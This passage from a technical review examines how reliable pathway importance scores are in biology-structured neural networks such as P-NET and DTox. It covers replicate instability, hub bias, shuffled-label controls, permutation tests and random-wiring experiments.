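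Esser-Skala and Fortelny retrained DTox 50 times with new random seeds, and the correlations between the replicates' scores ranged from 0.98 to −0.98. They used the example data supplied with the code, which has 500 compounds for training and 500 for testing, and computed scores for the 97 compounds active in a screen for mitochondrial damage. Hao and colleagues had an average of 5,178 compounds per assay, so the published models may be more stable than this range suggests.

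The small training set doesn't seem to explain the difference from P-NET, because the two networks have similar numbers of parameters per training example. The retrained DTox had about 91 parameters per training compound, if it was of average size. P-NET has about 71,000 weights and roughly 810 training tumours, or 88 weights per tumour.

The inputs are a more likely cause. DTox's 361 protein values all come from a chemical fingerprint of 166 yes-or-no features, so many of them must carry overlapping information. The extra neurons per pathway also give training more ways to reach the same prediction. Neither explanation has direct experimental support. Retraining DTox on fewer inputs that overlap less could test the first.

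Part of the difference may also come from how the two models define importance. P-NET's scores are absolute values, so a pathway that pushes the prediction towards metastasis in one replicate and away from it in another can have the same score in both. DTox's relevance scores can be negative, so they show such reversals. Esser-Skala and Fortelny also describe P-NET's agreement mostly node by node and DTox's as a range of correlations, so the comparison between the models is approximate.

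If two lists of 400 scores were unrelated and no small group of nodes dominated them, R would usually lie within about 0.1 of zero, so a negative correlation as strong as −0.98 suggests some kind of systematic reversal. Reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a node would not explain it, because that leaves both relevance and DeepLIFT scores essentially unchanged.

Relevance scores could differ between replicates because the networks' outputs differ. Suppose the backward pass starts from the sum that enters the final sigmoid, which is positive when the network predicts toxicity and negative when it doesn't. If two replicates classify a compound differently, their relevance scores start with opposite signs, and the scores of all nodes can reverse together. This would matter most for compounds that are hard to classify. Code documentation copied on Ecosyste.ms shows that DTox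 stores a separate score for each node and compound, so R may also depend on how the scores are combined across the 97 compounds.

A single dominant node could have the same effect. Suppose 100 of 101 nodes have identical scores in two replicates, half of them 0.1 and half −0.1, and the last node scores 10 in one replicate and −10 in the other. R is then −0.98. Dominant nodes are plausible in a hierarchy because the relevance of the whole network has to pass through the few nodes near the output.

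Two simple checks would distinguish these possibilities. If R rises to nearly 1 with absolute scores, the replicates rely on the same nodes but give them different signs. If R rises to nearly 1 without the few largest nodes, those nodes caused the reversal. If R stays low after both changes, the replicates rely on different pathways. Esser-Skala and Fortelny report neither check, so their result shows that DTox's scores are unreliable but not in which of these ways. Even a change in sign alone would be a problem for a toxicologist, who needs to know whether a pathway made the network more or less likely to predict toxicity.

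### Replicates in more recent work

Some networks' hidden nodes are stable across random starts. *D-LIM* (2026) presents a network that predicts the fitness of mutants by inferring hidden phenotypes. Across 30 training runs on artificial and real data, the inferred phenotypes were robust to random starting parameters. Each model had only two phenotypes to compare, which leaves fewer alternatives than hundreds of overlapping pathways. D-LIM also has an optional "spectral" starting procedure, which improved its predictions on six of eight datasets. If replicates share part of their starting point through this procedure, their agreement is weaker evidence that the data alone determine the phenotypes. In the plant simulation by Kontolati and colleagues, the four labelled nodes were similarly stable apart from their signs.

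Networks without biological wiring can give very unstable feature rankings. In *Consistency of feature attribution in deep learning architectures for multi-omics*, Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2026) trained networks on proteins, lipids and metabolites from human lung cells infected with influenza. In one dataset of 60 samples, every network distinguished infected from uninfected cells perfectly on held-out samples, but the SHAP rankings of the molecules varied a great deal between training runs. Even the molecules with the best average ranks sometimes fell from the top 1% to the middle of the list, and others that usually ranked very low occasionally came near the top.

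Unstable molecule rankings might matter less for biology-structured networks if the runs were only swapping molecules within the same pathways. Claborne and colleagues tested this idea by mapping each run's ranking to Gene Ontology terms and comparing the ten highest-ranked terms. The top ten terms also tended to differ between runs. The comparison is fairly strict, since a term that slips from tenth to eleventh place counts as lost, and the networks in this part of the study differed in their layer sizes as well as their random starts. It also compares terms assigned after training, not labelled nodes. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that rankings automatically become stable at the pathway level.

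The choice of attribution method modestly affects how much scores vary between trained networks. *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics* (2025) reports the relative standard deviation (standard deviation divided by mean) of DNA variants' scores across ten trained networks. The median was about 0.38 for a simple method based on the output's sensitivity to each input, and about 0.45 for both DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients. If labelled nodes behave like these inputs, replacing DeepLIFT with Integrated Gradients, as Glettig and colleagues did, should not have made P-NET's scores much more stable.

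### How often researchers run the test

In 2023, Esser-Skala and Fortelny reviewed 25 biology-structured models and found that researchers had trained only one, BIOS, in replicates. The 25 did not include Fortelny's own earlier model, whose scores he and a colleague had already found to change on retraining. DTox was the only reviewed model whose designers had compared its interpretations with those from networks trained on shuffled labels, a check for scores that arise without signal. Its scores still varied enormously with the random seed, so this check cannot replace retraining.

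The 2025 review of 86 papers by Selby and colleagues gives no updated figure for replicates. Only 22 of the papers compared their model with another biology-structured one, which suggests that systematic testing was still uncommon. Selby and colleagues warn that small samples can make interpretations unstable and call for systematic evaluation of how robust pathway-level interpretations are.

DeepBINN is one of the few examples Selby and colleagues give of a model designed with this problem in mind. It gives each pathway its own small network and uses the weight on that network's output as the pathway's importance. Its designers compare the pathways' ranks across random starts to obtain a list they call robust. Selby and colleagues attribute this claim to the designers and put "robust" in quotation marks. Their caution is reasonable, because a pathway could reliably receive a large weight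 for reasons unrelated to the disease.

Selby and colleagues and Kontolati and colleagues both cite the P-NET and DTox experiments as evidence that interpretations change with the division into training and test data as well as with the random start. But in those experiments, Esser-Skala and Fortelny changed the starting weights and kept the data the same, so measuring the effect of changing the patients requires separate experiments.

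### Averaging over replicates

Esser-Skala and Fortelny recommend averaging a node's scores over replicate networks. If replicates vary independently, the standard deviation of the average is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single score and n is the number of replicates. With a relative standard deviation of 0.45, as for DeepLIFT in the genomics benchmark, the standard deviation of the average falls to about 14% of the score with ten replicates and about 6% with 50. A second team that trained its own 50 networks in the same way should therefore get nearly the same averages.

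The average of the signed DeepLIFT scores also describes a combined model that averages the outputs of all the replicates, because each network's scores add up to its change in output. This no longer holds if one takes absolute values before averaging.

Keeping the signs when averaging scores can also mislead, as the results for DTox show. If two replicates score three nodes at (3, 2, 1) and (−3, −2, −1), every average is zero, so pathways that mattered in both networks appear unimportant. An average can also fail to match any actual network. Suppose a pathway scores 8 in half of the replicates and 0 in the other half, because training sends the signal either through it or through a neighbour. The average of 4 hides these two kinds of solution. Researchers should therefore publish the distribution of each node's scores along with the average. Claborne and colleagues likewise advise inspecting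 the variation between runs, and suggest combining scores when that variation is large.

Another option is to report which nodes consistently rank among the most important. *A comparative analysis of graph neural networks and classical machine learning* (2026) does this for a network that predicts antibiotic resistance in the bacterium *Acinetobacter baumannii*. Across five seeds, the lists of the 50 most important genes had an average Jaccard index of only 0.32, which means that two lists typically shared about 24 genes. However, 19 genes appeared in all five lists. The study treats these genes as material for hypotheses rather than as proven causes of resistance. This is sensible because a gene can rank highly in every run if it usually accompanies the gene that causes resistance.

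None of these methods can correct an error that all the replicates share. In the linear shared-gene example, if both of gene 2's starting weights come from the same distribution, the average scores for the patient with g = (1, 3, 0) approach 4 for pathway A and 3 for pathway B. If gene 2 really acts only through pathway B, the correct scores are 1 and 6, so further replicates would only increase the researcher's confidence in the wrong ranking. If the designer gave gene 2's link to pathway A larger starting weights, the averages would settle at different but equally stable values.

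A missing pathway causes a similar error. *Strategies to include prior knowledge in omics analysis with deep neural networks* considers a biological mechanism that no gene set in the database represents. The genes involved still predict the outcome, and their signal reaches the output through the other pathways they belong to. If they belong to only one other pathway, it could score highly in every replicate, and researchers would consistently credit the wrong process.

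The activation claim has the same weakness, since the strigolactone node in the plant simulation was a consistently poor measure of its hormone across seeds. P-NET's importance scores can be reproducible even when there is nothing to learn. When Esser-Skala and Fortelny assigned the tumours' outcomes at random and retrained the network, many nodes received similar scores across replicates.

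## Importance that comes from a node's place in the network

The network's wiring is one likely reason P-NET's importance scores are reproducible even with random outcomes. A hub, a node with many more connections than most, receives signals from more genes and lies on more routes to the output, which alone can give it a high score.

A hub's high score may describe the trained network correctly, because the network's prediction depends on the hub. But the hub may rank high only because curators have linked its pathway to so many genes, so the score doesn't show that the pathway matters in patients.

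### Degree, reachability and betweenness

In a small example network, genes 1 to 4 feed into pathway P, gene 5 into pathway Q and gene 6 into pathway R. P feeds into a broad process, S, while Q and R feed into another broad process, T. S and T feed into the output.

A node's degree is its number of direct connections, incoming and outgoing. P has four incoming and one outgoing, so its degree is 5. Reachability is the number of nodes whose signals can reach the node, including the node itself. Signals reach S from P and from genes 1 to 4, so its reachability is 6. Betweenness is the number of shortest paths between other pairs of nodes that pass through the node. Genes 1 to 4 each have one shortest path to S and one to the output, and all eight pass through P, so its betweenness is 8.

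| Node | Degree | Reachability | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Q | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| R | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| S | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| T | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Q and S have the same degree, but S has access to four genes and Q to only one. Degree counts only a node's immediate neighbours, while the other two measures depend on the rest of the network.

Suppose every gene has the value 1 in metastatic tumours and 0 in primary ones, all nodes are linear, and all weights are 1. For a metastatic tumour, S then contributes 4 to the output and T contributes 2 because of their positions in the network, even though all the genes are equally informative. Training would widen this gap because the penalty's slope for a weight is proportional to the activation that the connection carries. At first, the weight from P to S therefore changes four times as fast as the weight from Q to T. In P-NET, the tanh function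 limits this effect because no activation can exceed 1.

*Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data* (Fortelny and Bock, 2020) reports the same pattern in a simulation. The simulated network had ten lower hidden nodes and two upper ones, A and B. A was connected to two of the lower nodes and B to eight. When all inputs predicted the outcome equally well, B scored higher than A, and both scored higher than the lower nodes.

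### Two controls for P-NET

Fortelny and Bock had devised such equally informative inputs for their own knowledge-primed networks, and in 2023 Esser-Skala and Fortelny applied the method to P-NET. They marked every gene as mutated and amplified in all metastatic samples, and as unmutated with a normal number of copies in all primary samples. With these deterministic control inputs, each gene predicts the outcome perfectly, so only the wiring and the training procedure can make one node more important than another.

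The 51 networks that Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained on the control inputs had AUCs close to 1. Some nodes scored clearly higher than others, and the differences recurred across replicates. The nodes that scored highest on real data scored far lower on the control inputs, which Esser-Skala and Fortelny take as a sign that these nodes are reliable findings. Many other nodes scored at least as high on the control inputs as on real data.

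However, the comparison favours the top nodes. DeepLIFT divides the change in output among a layer's nodes. With deterministic inputs, more than 9,000 equally informative genes share that change, whereas with real data a few informative genes can account for most of it. The top genes will therefore exceed their control scores almost automatically, unless the deterministic inputs produce much larger outputs.

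The second control keeps the patients' real mutations and copy numbers but assigns the outcomes at random. The AUC on test patients was close to 0.5, as expected. A network can still fit chance patterns in its training data, and the importance scores then reflect which nodes it uses to fit them. These scores were reproducible and similar in scale to those from real outcomes, and some of P-NET's top nodes scored high even with random outcomes.

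The wiring may not be the only reason the shuffled-label scores were reproducible. Esser-Skala and Fortelny describe one random relabelling of the 1,013 samples and do not mention a new one for each network. If all the replicates trained on the same shuffled labels, a gene that happened to match those labels would score high in every replicate. Reshuffling the labels for each replicate would remove this possibility.

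Across all layers, scores from real data had a correlation of 0.48 with scores from shuffled labels and 0.25 with scores from deterministic inputs. A linear relationship with the shuffled-label scores therefore accounts for about 23% of the variation in the real scores (0.48 squared), and one with the deterministic-input scores accounts for about 6%. Most of the variation comes from other sources, including the random seed.

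The shuffled-label scores probably resemble the real scores more closely than the other control's scores do because they come from the same inputs as the real ones. A gene altered in many tumours can help a network fit random outcomes, but a gene altered in only two or three can hardly do so. Shuffled-label scores therefore depend on how often each gene is altered, as well as on each node's position. Esser-Skala and Fortelny attribute the scores from both controls to "network biases", which is too narrow a description of the shuffled-label scores.

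### Why P-NET's correction for degree was not enough

Elmarakeby and colleagues tried to prevent hub bias by dividing the scores of extremely well-connected nodes by their degree. Esser-Skala and Fortelny found that the corrected scores still correlated highly with reachability and betweenness, both for real data and for shuffled labels. The correlations with degree were weaker, which is partly to be expected because the correction had already lowered the scores of the nodes with the highest degree.

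Node S in the small network has only two connections, so no correction based on degree would single it out, yet more signals reach it than reach any other hidden node. The correction also leaves almost all nodes unchanged, because at most one node in 26 can exceed its threshold of five standard deviations above the mean, whatever the distribution of degrees.

The few nodes above the threshold lose most of their score. Suppose the mean degree is 10 and the standard deviation is 8, which puts the threshold at 50. A node with 50 connections and a score of 10 keeps that score, but with 51 connections, its score would drop to about 0.2.

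P-NET's gene nodes each receive exactly three inputs and have a reachability of 4, so reachability cannot explain differences between them. If position affects their ranking, it must do so through their outgoing connections to pathways. Esser-Skala and Fortelny do not list the deterministic inputs among the setups with high correlations, although wiring should matter most with those inputs. This may be because many tanh nodes are already close to their limit when all genes change at once, so extra inputs make little difference.

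Another approach is to fit a line that predicts each node's score from its degree and keep only the part of the score the line does not explain. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) uses this approach for breast cancer. Its graph neural network is a different type of model, which passes information between connected genes, but degree strongly influenced its importance rankings too. Well-known cancer genes still ranked high after the correction, so a hub can still have a real role in the disease. The method removes only the effect of degree, so in a network like P-NET it would miss nodes like S.

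### The differential importance score

Esser-Skala and Fortelny instead subtract a node's score under shuffled labels from its score on real data. For node i, the differential importance score is

Dᵢ = average of N(real score of i) − average of N(shuffled-label score of i)

where both averages are over replicate networks. N stands for quantile normalisation, which gives every list of scores the same set of values. It sorts each list, averages the values at each rank across the lists, and then assigns each node the average for its rank. Here is an invented example with four nodes and one list of each kind:

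| Node | Real score | Shuffled-label score | Real, normalised | Shuffled, normalised | Differential score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 4.5 | 9 | −4.5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4.5 | −3.5 |

The highest values in the two lists are 10 and 8, so the top node in each list gets their average, 9. Node B has the second-highest real score, but its differential score is the lowest because it scored even higher with shuffled labels.

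Esser-Skala and Fortelny interpret a positive score as importance beyond what the network's biases would produce. They interpret a score near zero or below as importance that comes from those biases, or that is even lower than the biases would produce. But the normalisation gives both lists the same values, so the differential scores always add up to zero. If some nodes score above zero, others must score below it, however much information the data contain about the outcome.

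A node that always ranks first under shuffled labels also cannot get a positive differential score, however strong the evidence in the real data. If B's real score were 100 instead of 6, B would rank first in both lists, and its differential score would be exactly 0. Fortelny and Bock found a similar limit in a network for T cell receptor signalling. ZAP70, an enzyme that T cells need for this signalling, was near the output and received the highest possible score on both real data and control inputs, so their correction did not identify it as important.

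Subtracting the shuffled-label score from the real score also assumes that a node's position affects both scores equally. A network trained on shuffled labels has only chance patterns to fit, and it may rely heavily on a frequently altered gene to fit them. It may use that gene differently when trained on real labels, because it can then use genuine associations. The shuffled-label score may therefore overstate how much of the real score comes from bias.

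### AR, MDM4 and TP53

Esser-Skala and Fortelny focused on P-NET's gene nodes. *AR*, the gene for the receptor through which male hormones act on prostate cells, had a highly positive differential score, and *MDM4* had a positive one. *TP53*, which encodes the tumour suppressor p53, had a negative score, although Elmarakeby and colleagues had ranked it highly. Esser-Skala and Fortelny conclude that network biases account for *TP53*'s importance, noting that the gene has many functions and is known to bias computational analyses.

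The result for *AR* agrees with a large literature, but almost any method would have found it. *Somatic driver mutation prevalence in 1844 prostate cancers identifies ZNRF3 loss* reports extra copies of *AR* in 395 of 555 metastatic, hormone-resistant tumours (71.2%). *The genomic landscape of metastatic castration-resistant prostate cancers reveals multiple distinct genotypes* describes 137 treatment-related *AR* alterations in hormone-resistant tumours and none in hormone-sensitive ones. Since P-NET's metastatic tumours were all resistant to hormone treatment, counting alterations in the two groups would have put *AR* at the top. Alterations in *AR* may also reflect a tumour's treatment history more than the reason it spread.

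For *TP53*, however, the literature contradicts the interpretation of the negative score. *The genomic landscape of metastatic castration-resistant prostate cancers* also found *TP53* mutations significantly more often in metastatic tumours than in 210 primary ones. The review *Omics Derived Biomarkers and Novel Drug Targets for Improved Intervention* describes the same enrichment in a comparison of 150 metastatic with 440 primary tumours. *TP53* therefore carries information about the outcome that P-NET predicts, and bias cannot be the whole reason for its high raw score.

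*TP53* may still deserve a lower rank than *AR*, because *TP53* alterations often appear earlier. In *Comparative genomics of primary prostate cancer and paired metastases*, all three patients with *TP53* alterations in their metastases already had them in the primary tumour. Activating *AR* alterations occurred only in the metastases. *TP53* is therefore less useful to a network that compares primary with metastatic tumours.

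*TP53* may still matter for metastasis, however. *Genomics of lethal prostate cancer at diagnosis and castration resistance* examined 470 biopsies taken at diagnosis from men who later developed metastatic, hormone-resistant disease. *TP53* was altered in 27% of them, markedly more than in a widely used reference collection of primary tumours. If one of these biopsies with altered *TP53* were in P-NET's data, it would be labelled "primary" and count as evidence against a link between *TP53* and metastasis, even though the cancer later spread.

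As evidence for *MDM4*, Esser-Skala and Fortelny cite laboratory experiments by Elmarakeby and colleagues. The experiments cannot show that the differential score is better than the raw one, because *MDM4* ranked high by both. They also give some support to *TP53*, because the MDM4 protein inhibits p53, and a drug that blocks MDM4 had a stronger effect on prostate cells with intact *TP53* than on cells with a mutated copy. The drug also blocks the related protein MDM2, so the experiment doesn't isolate *MDM4*, but it does suggest that p53 is part of the mechanism. If these results count as evidence for *MDM4*, they are also a reason not to dismiss *TP53* as a product of the wiring.

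Three well-studied genes are too few to validate a correction, especially when researchers compare them with the literature only after seeing the scores. A better test would be to list in advance some hubs with an established role in the disease and some without, then check whether the correction separates the two groups. Fortelny and Bock did something similar in a simulation where they knew which inputs carried the signal. Node B had more connections than node A, but a smaller share of its inputs were predictive, and the differential scores correctly distinguished the two effects. For P-NET, the other evidence is that the scores for four cancers became less alike after the correction.

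### Permutation tests

A differential score does not tell us how often chance alone would produce a difference of the same size. A permutation test does this by shuffling the labels many times and training a new network on each shuffled set. For each node, the researcher then counts how many of the shuffled-label scores are at least as high as the real one. With B shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled-label scores ≥ real score) / (B + 1)

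If four of 99 shuffled-label scores match or exceed the real score, p is 5/100, or 0.05. The test compares each node's real score only with scores from the same position in the network, and no subtraction is necessary. A high p-value means the test could not distinguish the node's score from chance, but it does not show that the pathway is unimportant.

The main obstacle is the number of nodes. At a threshold of 0.05, about 615 of P-NET's 12,302 gene and pathway nodes would pass by chance if the data contained no signal. The Bonferroni correction, the strictest common remedy, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.000004. Reaching that threshold would require training roughly 246,000 networks. Less strict corrections need fewer, but 50 replicate networks are not enough, since the smallest possible p-value would be 1/51, or about 0.02.

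Kraljevic (2025), in *A Permutation-Based Approach Applied to Biologically Informed Neural Networks*, a master's thesis from the University of Manitoba, tried to use fewer networks trained on scrambled labels. The networks were wired by Gene Ontology and trained to distinguish two types of lung cancer cells by their gene expression. Kraljevic divided the genes into clusters with similar expression and, for each cluster, trained one network on the real labels and 250 on scrambled labels. Kraljevic then fitted a smooth curve, the gamma distribution, to each node's 250 scores and used the area under the curve beyond the real score as an approximate p-value.

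With 250 scrambles, the formula above cannot give a value below 1/251, or about 0.004. Kraljevic's lowest value was 0.000019. Values this small depend on the shape of the fitted gamma distribution where there are no data, and Kraljevic acknowledges that this distribution may be the wrong choice.

Kraljevic evaluated the method against a standard pathway test, which checks whether a gene set contains more genes with altered expression than chance would explain. The AUC, which here measures how well the network's results identify the terms that are significant in the standard test, rose from around 0.6 with raw importance scores to between 0.79 and 0.83 with the new values. But this improvement appeared only after Kraljevic pooled the clusters. In the full dataset, the best single cluster reached 0.71 with the new values and 0.74 with raw scores.

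Pooling may have created part of the agreement between the two methods. A Gene Ontology term could appear in several clusters, on average between four and five in the full dataset, and Kraljevic kept its lowest value. Terms with many genes probably appear in more clusters, which gives them more chances of a low value, and they also tend to reach significance more easily in the standard test. Only two terms were in the top 25 by both methods, and one was "cytoplasm", which describes most of the inside of a cell. At every threshold Kraljevic tried, most of the terms that passed were not significant in the standard test. Because that test is an imperfect reference, the thesis is better evidence that permutation changes the rankings than that it makes them more accurate.

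### Choosing what to test against

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a more general case for such tests. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions whose signals predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for the large number of statistical tests. The paper argues that researchers can easily make similar errors with neural networks, since many methods give plausible explanations even for untrained networks. It therefore recommends that researchers treat an explanation as an estimate, report its uncertainty and test it against an explicit alternative.

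The researchers repeated the sentiment task with trained BERT. Simple classifiers that used its activations did better than guessing at every layer, but they didn't do significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on BERT copies with random weights. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only classifiers that used BERT's middle layers did significantly better than those trained on the random copies. These results are less decisive than they seem because, with 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a single copy that does as well as the trained model makes a result non-significant.

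For a biology-structured network, the simplest version of this test would keep the mask and replace the trained weights with random ones, to show whether training contributes to a node's score at all. Shuffled labels are a more demanding comparison, because those networks are also trained. Neither test changes the database connections, so researchers need to randomise the wiring to test whether the biological wiring contributes anything.

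The alternative can also be specific to one finding. For *TP53*, a researcher could keep the real labels and all other data but shuffle the *TP53* alterations among the tumours, then retrain many times. The gene would keep its connections and its frequency of alteration but lose its association with the outcome. If its real score clearly exceeded the scores from these networks, position and frequency could not explain the difference. Shuffling would also break the associations between *TP53* and other genes, so the test would not prove that *TP53* itself drives metastasis. It would still address the dispute more directly than subtracting a score obtained from networks trained without real outcomes.

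*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls passing a comparison with random networks "a very low bar". Passing is even weaker evidence that a node's label is correct, because none of these tests involves the label.

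## Replacing the biological wiring with random wiring

To test whether the biological wiring contributes anything, researchers replace the database's links with random ones and retrain the network on the same patients and outcomes. If the randomly wired network predicts just as well, the original network's accuracy does not depend on which genes the database assigns to which pathway.

Such a result would be less surprising than it sounds. *Strategies to include prior knowledge in omics analysis with deep neural networks* notes that neural networks and pathway databases have different objectives, so there is no obvious reason for a successful network to resemble a database. If the nodes are linear and every gene has at least one route to the output, the wiring cannot limit accuracy, because training can adjust the weight on that route until the gene has whatever effect best fits the data.

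### What each kind of random wiring keeps

The toy network with genes A to D has five links to two pathways. Researchers can randomise them in several ways:

| Wiring | "Cell cycle" | "DNA repair" | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | A, B, C | C, D | |
| Equal sparsity | B, D | A, B, C | Total number of links |
| Pathway sizes kept | A, B, D | A, D | Total, and genes per pathway |
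| All degrees kept | B, C, D | A, C | Total, genes per pathway, and pathways per gene |
| Gene names permuted | A, B, D | C, D | The whole pattern of links, with C and D in each other's places |

When only the pathway sizes stay the same, gene C loses both its links, and the network can no longer use that gene's measurements. A fall in accuracy might then come from the loss of gene C rather than the loss of the biological wiring. Keeping every node's degree the same avoids this problem. The usual procedure picks two links at random, exchanges their ends and repeats this many times. In the toy network, a single exchange between a link of gene A and a link of gene D gives the wiring in the table.

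Hubs survive this procedure, but the overlaps between pathways do not. Two real pathways with 50 genes in common may share hardly any afterwards. Permuting the gene names preserves both hubs and overlaps, but a hub's position then goes to a different gene. *Network tuned multiple rank aggregation and applications to gene ranking*, a 2015 paper on methods that rank genes using a protein interaction network, describes such a test. The methods, which are not neural networks, did worse with permuted names than with no interaction network at all, so the real network had contributed something.

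Researchers can also delete a fraction of the links or add new ones. This shows how much damage a model tolerates, but it also changes the sparsity (the share of possible links that are absent), so a drop in accuracy could come from the number of links as well as from incorrect links.

### Fifteen models with random pathways

The broadest test so far is *Sparsity is All You Need*. Its overview lists 20 models, but its results cover only 15, because two of the others had no available code and three lacked the data needed for predictions. The 15 include P-NET and other masked networks, as well as models that take pathways as graphs or images.

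To randomize the gene-to-pathway links, Caranzano and colleagues reassigned the genes at random but kept the pathway sizes. They compared the real and random versions of each model on 20 different splits of its samples into training and test sets. No model did significantly better with real pathways, and three did significantly better with random ones. P-NET's average AUC was 0.899 with the links from Reactome, 0.896 with random links between genes and pathways, 0.887 with random links between pathways, and 0.892 with both randomized.

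To check whether the first random wiring had performed unusually well by luck, Caranzano and colleagues generated 30 more for each of five models and ran each wiring 20 times. The first wiring was typical. They also removed the most predictive input features step by step, in case a few strong markers were hiding a benefit of the pathways, but found no significant difference between the biological and random wirings at any step.

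The advantage of random wiring in the three models is small. PathDNN, which predicts drug sensitivity, accounted for 80.6% of the variance with random pathways and 80.1% with real ones. DeepKEGG, which predicts whether a cancer will recur, had an AUC of 0.897 with random pathways and 0.892 with real ones, and most of that difference came from bladder cancer. The 20 runs of each model also reuse the same samples, so the usual tests, which assume independent runs, give p-values that are too low. These results therefore don't show that random pathways are better than real ones.

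The third model, MPVNN, predicts cancer survival. Its average C-index, the share of patient pairs in which the model correctly predicts who dies first, rose from 0.632 to 0.645 when random wiring replaced the real wiring. Of the ten tumour types, random wiring did better in six and real wiring in three, and lung cancer was a tie. In liver cancer, the C-index was 0.710 with real wiring and 0.598 with random wiring, a larger gap than any in favour of random wiring. MPVNN was not among the five models tested with 30 further wirings, so the liver result could be due to one unlucky random wiring. If it is not, the real pathways helped a good deal in liver cancer, even though random wiring did better on average.

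The other 12 models showed no significant difference, but this doesn't establish that real and random wiring are equally good. PASNet, which separates long-term from short-term survivors of a brain cancer, had an AUC of 0.600 with a standard deviation of 0.067 across runs. Even if the 20 runs were independent, the average would have a standard error of about 0.015, so a benefit of 0.01 or 0.02 could go undetected. PINNet, which detects Alzheimer's disease from gene expression, had an AUC of 0.974 with both kinds of wiring, which left little room for improvement.

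Random wiring that keeps only the pathway sizes also removes hubs, the minority of genes that belong to very many pathways. In PASNet, hubs raise the average to 6.5 pathways per gene, while the median is four. When genes are assigned to pathways at random, about 97% of them belong to two to 12 pathways, so the random version differs from the original in its hubs as well as its biology. If hubs make predictions worse, removing them could compensate for the loss of real pathways. A shuffle that also keeps the number of pathways each gene belongs to would separate the two effects.

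The title's claim about sparsity needs separate evidence, since the real and random versions are equally sparse. Caranzano and colleagues varied the sparsity of random wiring from 60% to 99% in five models. In two of them, BINN and DeepKEGG, a level other than the database's own gave significantly better results. They compared the levels on the test data, which favours whichever level happens to do best there, and they advise choosing the level on separate validation data in practice. The experiment gives no reason to think that biological databases have an ideal sparsity, and it doesn't show that sparsity is all these models need. The evidence better supports the conclusion that most of them predict about as well with random links as with the real ones.

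### Disease genes without disease pathways

Caranzano and colleagues then checked whether the randomised models still identified relevant genes. In PINNet, genes from AlzGene, a database of genes linked to Alzheimer's disease, contributed significantly to the predictions with both kinds of wiring. In DeepKEGG, 21 of the 100 most important features were tumour-related with real pathways and 20 with random pathways, according to the disease-gene database GeDiPNet. The similar counts suggest that the real pathways gave DeepKEGG little advantage in finding tumour-related features, but they don't show that either version did better than chance. If a fifth of all DeepKEGG's features were in GeDiPNet, 100 features picked at random would include about 20 of them.

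For PASNet and BINN, a network for protein measurements, the comparison used Spearman's correlation, which is Pearson's correlation computed on ranks. The rankings from real and random wiring had a correlation of 0.4 in PASNet and 0.56 in BINN. The PASNet correlation, which Caranzano and colleagues call "moderate to strong", should be compared with the correlation between replicates that all have the real wiring. Random wiring changed little in PASNet if those replicates correlate at 0.5, but a great deal if they correlate at 0.95.

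All four comparisons concern the inputs. A gene that differs between patients and healthy people will help almost any network that receives it, whichever pathway node passes its signal on. Known disease genes at the top of a ranking therefore show that the data contain the signal and that the network has detected it. They don't show which pathway carries the signal, as the example of the shared gene illustrated.

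Caranzano and colleagues decided against comparing pathways between the biological and randomized versions of PathCNN, a model whose explanations highlight whole pathways. They considered the comparison "meaningless" because a random set of genes no longer corresponds to any biological pathway. That is correct if the aim is to see whether two models discover the same biology, but the comparison would also help test whether a node's importance depends on its genes. Suppose the "cell cycle" node keeps its name, number of genes and place in the hierarchy, but receives random genes. If its importance score is as high as before across many random wirings, the genes that define the cell cycle cannot be the reason for the score. Unlike shuffling the outcome labels, this control keeps the real outcomes.

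### GONNECT, where the real links helped

Real wiring did better in a model with a different task. Lieftinck's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *From Latent to Blatant Space* (2025), presents GONNECT, an autoencoder wired according to the Gene Ontology. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct its input rather than predict an outcome. Its encoder compresses a sample into a shorter list of numbers, and its decoder reconstructs the sample from that list. Training penalizes the squared difference between the original and the reconstruction.

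Lieftinck trained GONNECT on the expression of 1,000 genes in 9,797 tumour samples from 32 types of cancer. To keep the network small, he merged Gene Ontology terms with few connections into their parents, which left nodes for 623 terms. He used the ontology's wiring in the encoder, the decoder or both, and left any half without it fully connected. For the random version, he swapped the ends of pairs of links until the wiring was thoroughly mixed. Each node kept the same number of incoming and outgoing links. He trained five networks of each kind.

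The networks with real links reconstructed gene expression better than those with random links in all three arrangements. Hubs cannot explain the difference, because the degrees were the same. But with a wired encoder, even the random version did about as well as a fully connected network. Lieftinck also measured how clearly the compressed samples grouped by cancer type. The random version scored slightly higher on average, and its scores varied more between networks.

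A small example suggests why the links matter more for reconstruction than for prediction. Suppose genes A and B always have the same value, C and D always have the same value, and the two pairs vary independently. A wired decoder must reconstruct all four genes from two linear nodes, each connected only to the genes in its own set. If the sets are {A, B} and {C, D}, each node carries the value of one pair and the reconstruction is perfect. If the sets are {A, C} and {B, D}, the decoder must reconstruct two unrelated genes from each node's single value, and half of the total variance is lost. Genes in a real pathway often rise and fall together, so real gene sets resemble the first case more than random ones do. A network that predicts a single outcome does not have to reconstruct every gene, so it gains less from using real gene sets.

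A wired encoder doesn't have this problem. With the sets {A, C} and {B, D}, the first node can copy A and give C zero weight, the second can copy D and give B zero weight, and a fully connected decoder can restore all four genes. This agrees with Lieftinck's finding that strict adherence to Gene Ontology harmed the decoder more than the encoder. The example also shows that a network with a wired encoder can reconstruct its input perfectly even though its nodes use only half the genes their labels stand for.

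Lieftinck also found that, for a given cancer type, the same nodes had similarly large activations in all five networks, but their signs were arbitrary, as in the plant simulation. The stable magnitudes don't show whether the nodes track the processes they are named after.

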